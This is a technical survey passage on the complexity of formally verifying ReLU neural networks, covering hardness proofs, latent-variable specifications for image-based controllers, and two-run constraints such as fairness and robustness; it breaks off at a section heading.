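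Froese and colleagues encode an assignment in the digits of one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the question is whether it can be satisfied with exactly three of them true. The input 472 represents the assignment in which variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input has reached, which gives 4. The network subtracts 400 and finds the next digit from the remaining 72 in the same way. Later layers check whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

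A ReLU network can't jump from one digit to the next, so it uses short ramps. At 399.75, for example, the first digit comes out as 3.5. Froese and colleagues design the later layers so that, even with such values, the output is positive only if the formula has a satisfying assignment of the required kind. The construction also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the network's maximum to within a constant factor, since such an approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one.

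Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that the violation query is NP-complete even for networks with at most four nodes per layer. Their network simulates a computer one step at a time, so its depth grows with the number of steps. It stores the computer's memory in two numbers, written in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. A number that begins with 1 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that begins with 3 lies between 5/6 and 1, so the network can read the first digit with a ramp across the gap.

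The set of allowed inputs is a box, and most numbers in it contain invalid digits, so they don't represent any memory. The network therefore keeps a fourth value that rises above zero when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never falls again. The output condition requires this value to be zero, which excludes the invalid inputs. Bournez and colleagues also study running the same narrow network repeatedly, which can make the problem even harder.

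### Few inputs and few layers

In every hardness proof, either the number of inputs or the depth grows. The 3-SAT network has one hidden layer but an input for every variable. The networks with one input or four nodes per layer are deep. If both the number of inputs and the depth are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, showed this for networks with one hidden layer. With two inputs, each ReLU node switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and the network is linear in each region between the lines. Three lines create at most seven regions, fewer than the eight activation patterns that three nodes could have in principle. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and n of them create at most

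*C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)*

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes. Ferlez and Shoukry list the regions and solve one linear program in each for every inequality that the output must satisfy.

For a network with five inputs and 300 nodes in one hidden layer, the bound is about 20 billion regions. That is a lot of linear programs, but far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows like nᵈ, where n is the number of nodes, so the running time is polynomial in n. Doubling the number of nodes multiplies the number of regions by about 32 with five inputs and by about 1,000 with ten.

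Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for *two-level lattice* networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but the result does not show that every network with few inputs is easy to verify because, as they point out, the rewritten network can be exponentially larger than the original.

### Can the exponent be avoided?

An algorithm whose running time is nᵈ quickly becomes impractical as d grows. A running time such as 2ᵈ·n² would be much better, because d would affect only the multiplier and not the power of n. Problems that have such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gave such an algorithm for deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, but left open whether one exists for a basic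 verification problem, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can produce every real number.

Froese and colleagues showed that the answer is no, under standard assumptions. They start from a version of the mutual friends problem in which the task is to decide whether a company with k departments has a group of k mutual friends, one from each department. Checking every possible group takes a number of steps that grows like the kth power of the number of people, and in every known algorithm the exponent grows with k.

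Suppose there are three departments with two people each, labelled 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. The network has three inputs, one per department, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes:

- Each department contributes 1 when its input equals the label of one of its people, and 0 when the input is more than 1/8 away from both labels.
- Each pair of departments contributes 1 when their two inputs add up to the total for a pair of friends. If 2 and 8 are friends, for example, there is a spike where the first two inputs add up to 10.

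With these labels, each total identifies a single pair of people. The output reaches 6 if the inputs name three mutual friends, and it never exceeds 5 if no such group exists. Having more people means more hidden nodes but no more inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would give one for the friends problem. Complexity theorists consider that very unlikely.

Froese and colleagues also derive a more precise bound from the *exponential time hypothesis*, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the conjecture holds, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Listing the regions as Ferlez and Shoukry do is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. Their result and the hardness result together show that verification takes polynomial time for each fixed number of inputs, but the exponent has to rise with that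 number.

The same approach works for deeper networks, since each layer cuts the previous layers' regions into smaller ones. With ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n nodes in each hidden layer, the running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. Froese and colleagues show that this running time is also essentially optimal in the worst case.

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Each layer can cut a region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so the network can have up to about 10³⁸ regions. Solvers can still answer queries about these networks, because a single bound can rule out violations in a huge number of regions at once.

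### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs are carefully constructed, with weights such as exactly 1 or 1/2 and spikes in exactly the right places. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so such exact coincidences are unlikely. One might therefore hope that hard networks are rare and that slightly changing their weights would make them easy.

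*Smoothed analysis* makes this hope precise. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. An algorithm does well by this measure only if it is fast on average near every instance, including the worst ones. Smoothed analysis helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

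*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applied this idea to verification. The adversary chooses a ReLU network, an input box and an upper limit on the output. Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, rounds the results to a fixed number of binary digits, and clips them to the range from −2 to 2. The box and the limit stay the same, and the verifier has to give the correct answer for the noisy network every time.

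Soltanalian proved that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits and 1/σ, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. If NP were contained in BPP, every problem in NP, including 3-SAT, would have a fast algorithm, as it would if P = NP. Most theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

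The main difficulty in the proof is that the small errors in a large network's many weights add up, and this noise can change the answer. If the outputs for a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one differed by only a fixed amount, the noise could be larger than the difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

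The network has four ReLU nodes for each clause. Three of them add 1/3 for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts the excess when more than one is true. A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 and a false one 0. As in Wurm's network, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at the same time.

For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 if at least a tenth of the clauses must fail. Setting the limit at 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on both sides. Soltanalian's bounds imply that noise of this size shifts the output by at most about 52 on average, even at the input it affects most. The probability that the noise changes the answer is below e⁻⁷⁵⁰. The noise is no more likely to change the answer for larger formulas, because its effect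 and the margin both grow in proportion to the number of clauses.

One could then use a verifier that was fast on average to solve 3-SAT problems of this kind. One would build the network, add the noise, run the verifier and stop it if it took much longer than expected. An "unsafe" answer would mean the formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian shows that the total probability of error, including the chance of stopping too early, is below 1/3.

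The theorem shows that random-looking weights are not enough to guarantee that a network is easy to verify, which rules out one explanation for why trained networks might be. It does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify, because the adversary still designs the original network and the noise is small enough to preserve its structure. At about twice this noise level, Soltanalian's bounds no longer guarantee that the noise leaves the answer unchanged. Trained networks could also be easier for other reasons, such as having few ReLU nodes that a solver needs to split, as was often the case with ACAS Xu.

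## What changes when latent variables are quantified as well as inputs?

The results so far assume that linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs. That suits ACAS Xu, but not a network that steers a car using camera images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined such a network from Audi, which takes an image of the road and returns the car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. Linear inequalities can express "far to the left" because the output is a few numbers, but nobody knows how to describe the images of a road bending right with inequalities on pixel values.

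Allowing every possible image as input doesn't help. Cheng and colleagues report that the solver then always finds counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject these counterexamples.

One remedy is to describe how the images arise. The curve of the road, the car's position in its lane and the light largely determine what the camera records. These unobserved quantities are called latent variables. A generator g, usually a network trained on example images, turns latent values z into an image g(z). The user sets limits on z, and the solver searches over z instead of pixels.

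### Moving the search to the latent variables

Let Z be the set of allowed latent values. The constraint then covers every image that the generator can produce from Z:

*For all x, if there exists z in Z with x = g(z), then N(x) is in B.*

This looks like an alternation, but "there exists" stands inside the "if" part. "If P, then Q" means "not P, or Q", and the "not" turns "there exists" into "for all":

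*For all x and all z in Z, if x = g(z), then N(x) is in B.*

For each z, only one x equals g(z), so we can substitute it and drop x:

*For all z in Z, N(g(z)) is in B.*

A violation is therefore a z in Z such that N(g(z)) is outside B, so the violation query still has one existential block. If g is a ReLU network, g followed by N is a deeper ReLU network, so the query stays in NP.

Unlike the rewriting for hidden activations, this one doesn't need exactly one value to fit each input. Several values of z may produce the same image, and many images aren't produced by any z.

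The earlier network, which returns the larger of two inputs, violated a limit of 1.5 at the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. If both inputs instead come from one latent variable z between 0 and 1, with x₁ = z and x₂ = 1 − z, the output is the larger of z and 1 − z. This never exceeds 1, so the constraint holds. But the network will still exceed the limit if a sensor delivers the pair (1, 2).

### Latent variables in the conclusion

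The rewriting works because z appears only in the "if" part. Suppose a car's view of the pavement is blocked by a parked van, so the image is the same whether or not a pedestrian stands behind it. One might require that the car always has an action that is safe either way:

*For every observation x there exists an action a such that, for every hidden state z with g(z) = x, a is safe in z.*

The action may depend on x but not on z, so this formula has three quantifier blocks, which in general cannot be merged by rewriting the formula. If the generator and the safety condition are piecewise linear, the question is in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy by a 1985 theorem of Sontag, on which Wurm relies.

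The quantifiers no longer alternate when the question is about a particular controller, because the network N determines the action. The requirement becomes "for all z, N(g(z)) is safe in z".

It also disappears when there are only a few possible actions. With five advisories, as in ACAS Xu, a violation consists of one observation and, for each advisory, a hidden state that fits the observation and makes that advisory unsafe. The observation and the five hidden states can all go into a single "there exist" block. This doesn't work for a steering angle, which can take infinitely many values.

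### Generators in front of the model

Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. Their generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables for other variation, such as how visible the centreline dashes are. Combining the generator with the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for all images the generator can produce.

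The verification required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) notes that the original camera images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, while the verified controller received 8 × 16 greyscale images. A smaller ReLU network also replaced the original generator and approximated its output.

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) measured how a generator changes the counterexamples. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into latent variables and whose decoder reconstructs the image from them. They placed only the decoder in front of the model. They tested a classifier of clothing images against 20 constraints, such as "if the image is classified as a sneaker, then 'sandal' scores higher than 'shirt'". They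 ran four search methods and three verifiers, with and without the decoder.

A counterexample's similarity to the training data was measured by how well a larger autoencoder could reconstruct it. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Without the decoder, the search methods returned what looked like noise, while many of the images found with it were recognisable as boots, trousers or sandals. However, the generated counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests that the score is biased towards images that look like an autoencoder's output.

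The decoder also allowed the verifier nnenum to produce 25 proofs, whereas no verifier proved any of the constraints over all images. The decoder in these tests had only two latent variables and 24 hidden nodes. Because most of the verifiers accepted only ReLUs, Toledo and colleagues replaced its final sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, with a ramp built from two ReLUs. They let each latent variable range over three standard deviations on either side of its mean. The resulting box contains about 99.5 percent of the latent distribution with two latent variables, but would contain only about 76 percent with 100.

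The verifiers did not scale to DroNet, a drone controller with more than 475,000 nodes, so Toledo and colleagues could only search for violations. The search found violations of all ten constraints without a generator, six with an autoencoder, and two with a GAN. The other four constraints with the autoencoder and the other eight with the GAN remain unproved.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, also used latent variables to define the input conditions. They trained an autoencoder with eight latent variables on 80 × 64 images from a driving simulator and grouped the images by steering action. For each group, they built a polytope (a region with flat sides) around its latent values. One constraint requires the controller to steer in the positive direction for every image generated from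 the "positive steering" polytope. Two controllers satisfied all five constraints, and each check took less than a second.

How much this proves depends on how the images are labeled. Parameshwaran and Wang describe recording the simulator autopilot's steering, but their formal definition groups images by the output of the controller under test. Under that definition, a controller that confused left and right bends would also mislabel the groups.

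### Diffusion models and world models

Newer generators produce better images but can be harder to verify. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, running a network at each step, so a solver has to handle many copies of the network in sequence. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes verification over the latent space of a diffusion model that plans trajectories. Verification took considerably longer than with GANs, even though the experiments used short trajectories, few steps and a version of the model that adds randomness only at the start.

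Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, designed a small generator for the solver. The generator, a world model that predicts what a sensor would observe, takes the vehicle's state and a few latent variables with physical meanings, such as lighting. A range of latent values therefore corresponds to a range of conditions, whereas a GAN's latent variables usually have no clear meaning. On colour images from an emergency-braking simulation, the model's structural similarity to held-out frames was 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with about 130 times as many parameters.

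Akinwande and colleagues divided the car's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using the colour world model, they proved 4,677 safe, found violations in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, most of which they had not yet analysed. The analysis took 550 GPU-hours. Many of the violations have little to do with vision, because the simulated car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 m/s² and so can't stop in time from about 32 percent of the starting states, even with full braking from the first moment.

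The NP argument above doesn't cover this generator. Its latent variables rescale image features that depend on the unknown state, so the formula multiplies two unknowns, which the theory of real addition doesn't allow. The solver can still compute sound bounds on such a product.

### Searching over features instead of images

A good decoder is often larger than the network it helps verify. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out that the decoder may also miss some variations in the inputs. If it never draws glasses, for example, verification may wrongly suggest that glasses don't affect the classifier.

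They avoid running the decoder during verification. Split the network N into early layers F, which extract features from the image, and later layers H, which classify them. Then train an invertible encoder e that maps the features to latent variables. For an image x with latent value z = e(F(x)),

*N(x) = H(F(x)) = H(e⁻¹(z)).*

Checking H(e⁻¹(z)) for all z in Z is enough to cover every image whose latent value lies in Z, so the query doesn't need to include the image or the early layers. The decoder is used only to train the encoder and to turn counterexamples back into images.

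Hanspal and Lomuscio tested a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs that predicts gender from 128 × 128 photos of faces. In each of 100 queries, they checked whether its prediction stays the same along a straight line in latent space between two views of a head.

| Method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Mean time for a safe query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
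| ResNet-18 decoder | 0 | 21 | 79 | none proved |
| Inverted encoder, 192 latent variables | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 s |

The inverted encoder is clearly faster. Each method checks a different set, so the inverted encoder's higher share of safe answers doesn't mean the classifier is safer than the decoder results indicated.

The guarantee extends in principle to real images as well as generated ones, but in these queries Z is a line in a high-dimensional space, and apart from its two endpoints, the latent values of real images will almost never lie exactly on it. A box around an image's latent value would cover real neighbours, but with 32 latent variables, Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify boxes only up to a radius of 0.01, and for fewer than a tenth of the queries.

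Counterexamples also need checking, because the decoder isn't an exact inverse and the decoded picture may not fool the full network. Only 34 percent of the counterexamples for faces fooled it, compared with 85 percent for traffic signs. A short search near each failed counterexample raised these figures to 100 percent for faces and 92 percent for traffic signs.

### Learned detectors in the constraint

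A network can also recognise the relevant inputs instead of generating them. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that must slow down at a stop sign. They train a second network d to detect stop signs and write the constraint as

*For all x, if d(x) = "yes", then N(x) = "decelerate".*

The violation query is true if there exists an image for which d outputs "yes" and N does something else. It contains two networks but only one quantifier block, and Xie and colleagues could run it on Marabou with small changes. They recommend training the detector d and the model N on different data so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

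Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 queries on small networks that classified digits or traffic signs. All the proofs were for the constraint that the classifier must name a given traffic sign whenever the detector recognises it. The remaining queries all produced counterexamples, except one that timed out. They suspect that the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels. A detector that rarely recognises the sign would also make such a constraint easier to satisfy.

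For Audi's network, Cheng and colleagues attached the detector to a late layer. The solver then checked whether any feature values made the detector report a right-hand bend while the remaining layers steered far left. If none did, no image could produce that combination. Allowing all feature values was too permissive, so they limited the values, and the differences between neighbouring nodes, to the ranges that occurred on the training images.

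With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in an adjacent lane, the detector did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information irrelevant to the waypoint.

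A detector's misses weaken the proof, because the solver never checks those images. Cheng and colleagues therefore give a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it. They also require the network to be safe on every missed training image. If 10 percent of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 2 percent of those, γ is 0.2 percent. But a driver on such a bend faces a 2 percent chance of a miss.

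### Images the generator cannot produce

Generator-based proofs cover only what the generator can produce, which is the main objection to them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concedes this, but points out that a failed proof comes with a counterexample. Someone can inspect the counterexample to see whether the model or the generator is at fault, and add training data where the generator is weak. This exposes images that the generator renders badly, but not images that it leaves out, because those never appear as counterexamples.

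Coverage tests check for these omissions. For each real image, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce for the same aircraft position. One of their small generators showed signs of mode collapse, meaning too little variety in its output. Each such test has a single quantifier block, "there exists z". Full coverage would require that for every real image there exists a z that produces something close to it. This statement has a quantifier alternation, and it also needs the formal definition of "real image" that was missing to begin with. In practice, coverage tests can only check a sample of real images.

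Another reply is to allow some error in every pixel. Suppose each real image differs from some generated image by at most ε per pixel. Then it would be enough to prove that

*for all z in Z and all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, N(g(z) + δ) is in B.*

This still has one quantifier block, but it brings back a variable for every pixel, and ε may have to be large. The root-mean-square pixel error of Akinwande and colleagues' best model was 0.032 on the taxiing images and 0.118 on the colour braking images. ε would have to be at least as large as these errors to cover all the held-out images at the latent values used for that measurement.

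Parameshwaran and Wang avoid the extra variables by retraining the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added blur, so that its eight latent variables also represent these changes. One controller satisfied all five constraints when brightness varied by up to 40 percent, but at 50 percent it failed two, including one on the direction of steering. The other controller failed a constraint at 20 percent. These checks took under a second, while checks directly on the pixels took three to five seconds, but the two kinds cover different sets of images. The results still depend on how well the decoder reproduces the altered images.

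Cheng and colleagues add a monitor that runs while the car is driving. It compares each new image's features with the ranges used in the proof and raises a warning when they fall outside. The training images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, so images from other roads might have features outside those ranges. The monitor can detect that the proof's assumption has failed, but it can't detect that the detector has missed a bend if the image's features are within the ranges.

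## Do constraints that compare two runs of a model cost more?

Every constraint so far applies to one run of the model, so a single input is enough to violate it. Other requirements compare two runs. Bollig gives the example of a network that decides on loans using the applicant's age, gender, salary and other details. To show that gender influenced a decision, we need to compare two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions.

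Computer scientists call such constraints *hyperproperties*. The main examples all require that whenever two inputs x and x′ meet one condition, another condition also holds:

| Constraint | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | x and x′ agree on every public field | N(x) = N(x′) |
| Monotonicity | x′ is x with one chosen field raised | N(x) ≤ N(x′) |
| Counterfactual fairness | x′ is x with a protected attribute switched | both get the same classification |
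| Global robustness | x and x′ differ by at most ε in every field | the outputs differ by at most δ |
| Equivalence of N and M | x = x′ | N(x) = M(x′) |
| Inversion | N(x) and N(x′) both lie in B | x and x′ are at most δ apart |

Non-interference comes from computer security, where public outputs must not depend on secret data. Regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring, for example by requiring that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. Equivalence lets an engineer replace a large network with a smaller one. The fairness constraint switches only the protected attribute, so a network can satisfy it and still infer gender from other fields.

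### Two copies of the network

A solver can check all of these constraints with the methods for single runs. It takes two copies of the network, gives each its own inputs and hidden activations, and ties the inputs together with extra conditions. This is the *product construction*, or self-composition. For monotonicity, the violation query becomes

*there exist x, x′, h and h′ such that h fits the network at x, h′ fits it at x′, x′ is x with the chosen field raised, and N(x) > N(x′).*

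The constraint begins with "for all x, for all x′", which is one quantifier block, so its negation also has only one. The formula roughly doubles in size, from 300 ReLU nodes to 600 for an ACAS Xu network.

The earlier network, which returns the larger of two inputs, violates non-interference if x₁ is public and x₂ is secret. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) agree on the public field but give different outputs, 1 and 2. The network is monotone in both inputs, because raising either one never lowers the maximum.

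A tool built only for equivalence can also check non-interference. Wurm builds two networks that both take the public fields and two versions of the secret fields. One network ignores the second version and the other ignores the first. They are equivalent exactly when the original network satisfies non-interference.

An earlier paper, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024), does the same for global robustness by building the tie between the inputs into the network. The network takes x and a list of unrestricted numbers y, and computes

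*2ε·(ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(yᵢ − 1) − 1/2)*

for each yᵢ. The result can be any number from −ε to ε and nothing else. (The published formula has ε in place of 2ε, which covers only half of this range.) The network adds these numbers to x to get x′, runs both copies, and outputs the amount by which their results differ beyond δ. The original network is robust exactly when this output is always zero.

### The complexity of comparing two runs

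For ReLU networks, all the constraints in the table are co-NP-complete, as are safety constraints on one run. They are in co-NP by the same argument as for single runs, applied to the activation patterns of both copies of the network. For inversion, the argument needs an extra step when distance is Euclidean.

The hardness proof for monotonicity starts from Wurm's 3-SAT network M, whose maximum output is the largest number of clauses that can be true at the same time. For a formula with m clauses, let

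*g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1)),*

where z is the list of M's inputs. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives M(z) = m and g(z) = 1. If it is not, M(z) is at most m − 1 for every z, so g is zero everywhere.

Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and a final node:

*F(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).*

The constraint is that raising t must never lower F.

- **The formula is unsatisfiable.** Then g(z) = 0 for every z, so F(z, t) = ReLU(−t) = 0 for every allowed t. The output never changes, and the constraint holds.
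- **The formula is satisfiable.** Choose z with g(z) = 1. Then F(z, 0) = 1 and F(z, 1) = 0, so raising t lowers the output and violates the constraint.

F is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Building F takes linear time, so a fast monotonicity checker would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The negative weight on t has no effect unless g is positive somewhere, and finding out whether it is means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

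Wurm had already proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete. That paper covers a more general kind of monotonicity rule. The newer proof uses a network with only ReLU nodes.

The function g gives short proofs for other constraints too. If every input is secret, non-interference requires the network to be constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For equivalence, one compares g with a network that always returns zero. For fairness, t becomes the protected attribute, and switching it replaces t with 1 − t. The network gives one class a score of 1 and the other a score of

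*2 − 2·ReLU(g(z) + t − 1).*

If g is always zero, the second class always wins, 2 to 1. At a satisfying assignment, the second class scores 2 when t = 0 but 0 when t = 1, so switching the attribute changes the classification.

Checks in the same complexity class can take different amounts of time. Two copies of a network with 300 ReLU nodes have 2⁶⁰⁰ combined activation patterns, the square of the 2³⁰⁰ for one copy. If solving time is exponential in the number of undecided nodes, doubling that number squares the exponential factor.

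### When an output reveals the input

The inversion constraint is unusual because a network protects privacy when the constraint *fails* for small δ. If all inputs with an output in B are close together, anyone who sees such an output learns roughly what the input was, whereas they learn less if some of those inputs are far apart.

For the maximum network, suppose x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2. Someone who learns that the output is between 1.9 and 2 can infer that x₂ is also between 1.9 and 2, but learns nothing about x₁.

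A violation of the constraint is a pair of inputs with outputs in B that are more than δ apart. If distance means the largest difference in any field, this condition is linear. Euclidean distance requires

*(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ′)² > δ²,*

which real addition can't express. Wurm shows that violations nevertheless have short proofs:

1. Guess the activation patterns of both runs. All the other conditions are now linear, so the pairs (x, x′) that meet them form a polyhedron.
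2. The squared distance is a convex function, so its largest value on any line segment is at one of the ends. If the polyhedron is bounded, one can move from any point to a corner, or vertex, without reducing the distance. The maximum is therefore at a vertex.
3. A vertex is the solution of linear equations taken from the constraints, so its coordinates have polynomially many digits. The proof consists of the activation patterns and the vertex, and a checker only has to calculate the squared distance and compare it with δ².

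If the polyhedron is unbounded and the distance can grow without limit, the proof is instead a direction in which it grows. Maximizing a convex quadratic function over a polyhedron is NP-hard, so finding the best vertex can be hard, but membership in NP requires only that a short proof exist.

In the example, the pair of inputs (0, 1.9) and (1, 2) is such a vertex. They are √1.01 (about 1.005) apart, and no other pair with outputs between 1.9 and 2 is farther apart.

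Wurm's hardness proof for inversion has a weakness. When the constraint holds in that proof, no input has an output in B at all, so there is nothing to reveal. Wurm leaves open whether the problem stays hard when some input does reach B, but the function g can settle this. Let the network output

*g(z) + ReLU(1 − |t| − |z₁| − … − |zₙ|),*

with t again between 0 and 1, and let B contain all outputs of at least 1. The all-zero input always reaches B. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it is the only one that does. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying z reaches B for every t, which gives two inputs at distance 1. With δ = 1/2, the constraint therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

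Inversion also concerns only the worst case. One of two inputs that are far apart may never occur in practice, so a network can resist inversion in this sense and still leak information about real people.

### Why trained models fail the exact versions

The main objection to exact non-interference is that almost no trained model satisfies it. If the secret field correlates with anything in the training data, training will usually give it some influence on the output. A change of 0.0001 in a loan score violates the constraint just as much as a change from approval to refusal. Wurm therefore considers exact non-interference the wrong specification for trained models.

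Allowing a small difference fixes this without making the problem harder. The constraint then requires N(x) and N(x′) to differ by at most δ whenever the public fields agree, and the formula still has one quantifier block and needs only linear conditions. Wurm suggests instead comparing the sets of outputs for two populations, which adds a quantifier alternation.

Classifications have a similar problem, and a tolerance on the scores doesn't solve it. Suppose a classifier must give the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other. If it uses two labels on a connected set of inputs, then inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between them can be arbitrarily close, which violates the constraint. Wurm (2024) notes that only very artificial functions avoid this, such as those whose two top scores are tied across a strip between the classes.

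Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, respond by exempting inputs about which the network is unsure. Their constraint is

*for all x and x′, if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x is above κ, both get the same label.*

For fairness, two inputs are "close" if they differ in the protected attribute and are nearly the same otherwise. A classifier may change its label at a decision boundary if its confidence there is low. This makes the constraint achievable, but a network that is never confident satisfies it automatically, so the result is only informative if the network's confidence is reasonably well calibrated.

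### What verification costs in practice

Athavale and colleagues ran the product construction in Marabou on four small networks, each with at most 50 neurons. They had trained the networks on public data about people to predict credit risk, income, reoffending and bar exam results. Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into confidences, so they replaced it with a piecewise linear approximation.

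The credit network had robustness violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7. A 45-second search over thresholds found that the network was robust from 0.75 upward. The proofs for the other three networks, at thresholds above 0.5, took at most 50 seconds each.

Fairness proofs could take much longer. Marabou proved the credit network fair with respect to gender in 10 seconds and age in 11 seconds, both at a threshold of 0.5. For the reoffending network, it found counterexamples to fairness with respect to ethnicity in 18 seconds at a threshold of 0.5 and in 26 seconds at 0.99, but it took 171 minutes to prove fairness at 0.999.

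Approximating softmax also left the reoffending network's fairness unknown at confidence thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999. The network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, which was the real network's confidence when Athavale and colleagues ran it on a counterexample.

Verifying larger networks requires methods that use the similarity between the two runs. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −10 to 10 in both copies, but the two inputs never differ by more than 0.1. Bounding each copy separately gives outputs between 0 and 10, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 10. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. A method called RaVeN carries bounds on these differences from layer to layer, along with bounds on each copy.

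RaVeN's relaxation still loses some precision. If the difference between the two arguments lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the relaxation allows equal arguments to give outputs 0.05 apart. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, remove this error by splitting on which copy has the larger argument. If the second argument exceeds the first by *d*, the second output exceeds the first by between 0 and *d*, so equal arguments must give equal outputs.

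Their tool, SABRE, runs RaVeN first and starts splitting if RaVeN fails. They tested it on 817 global robustness queries about networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. RaVeN solved 115 queries and splitting solved another 204, which left about 60 percent unsolved.

For ACAS Xu, the two stages together solved 109 of 230 queries, with a limit of seven minutes each. Three tools in the 2026 competition solved all the single-run ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each. The constraints and methods differ, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the second copy, but two-run verification is much less advanced than single-run verification.

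For the image networks, "global" robustness covered only a small part of the input space. Fukuda and colleagues compared pairs of images within a box around a given image, where each pixel could change by at most 12/256 of its range, so a proof for that box doesn't apply to images outside it.

Splitting on differences, as SABRE does, was not always best. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 queries that RaVeN could not, compared with 9 and 12 for two methods that split individual ReLUs. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, SABRE solved 23, compared with 31 and 28. The other two methods did better there when the images had to be very close, while SABRE did better at the largest distance tested. SABRE is also incomplete. Splitting on every difference does not determine whether each ReLU is active, so the bounds may remain too loose to settle the query.

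## What does nesting quantifiers cost in general?

Constraints on one or two runs of a model have a single quantifier block and stay at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. Other requirements need alternating quantifiers. For example, a regulator might demand that for every refused loan application there exists a small change that would get it approved. For piecewise linear networks, each further block raises the complexity by at most one level, as long as the formula doesn't multiply two unknowns together.

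### One level for each block

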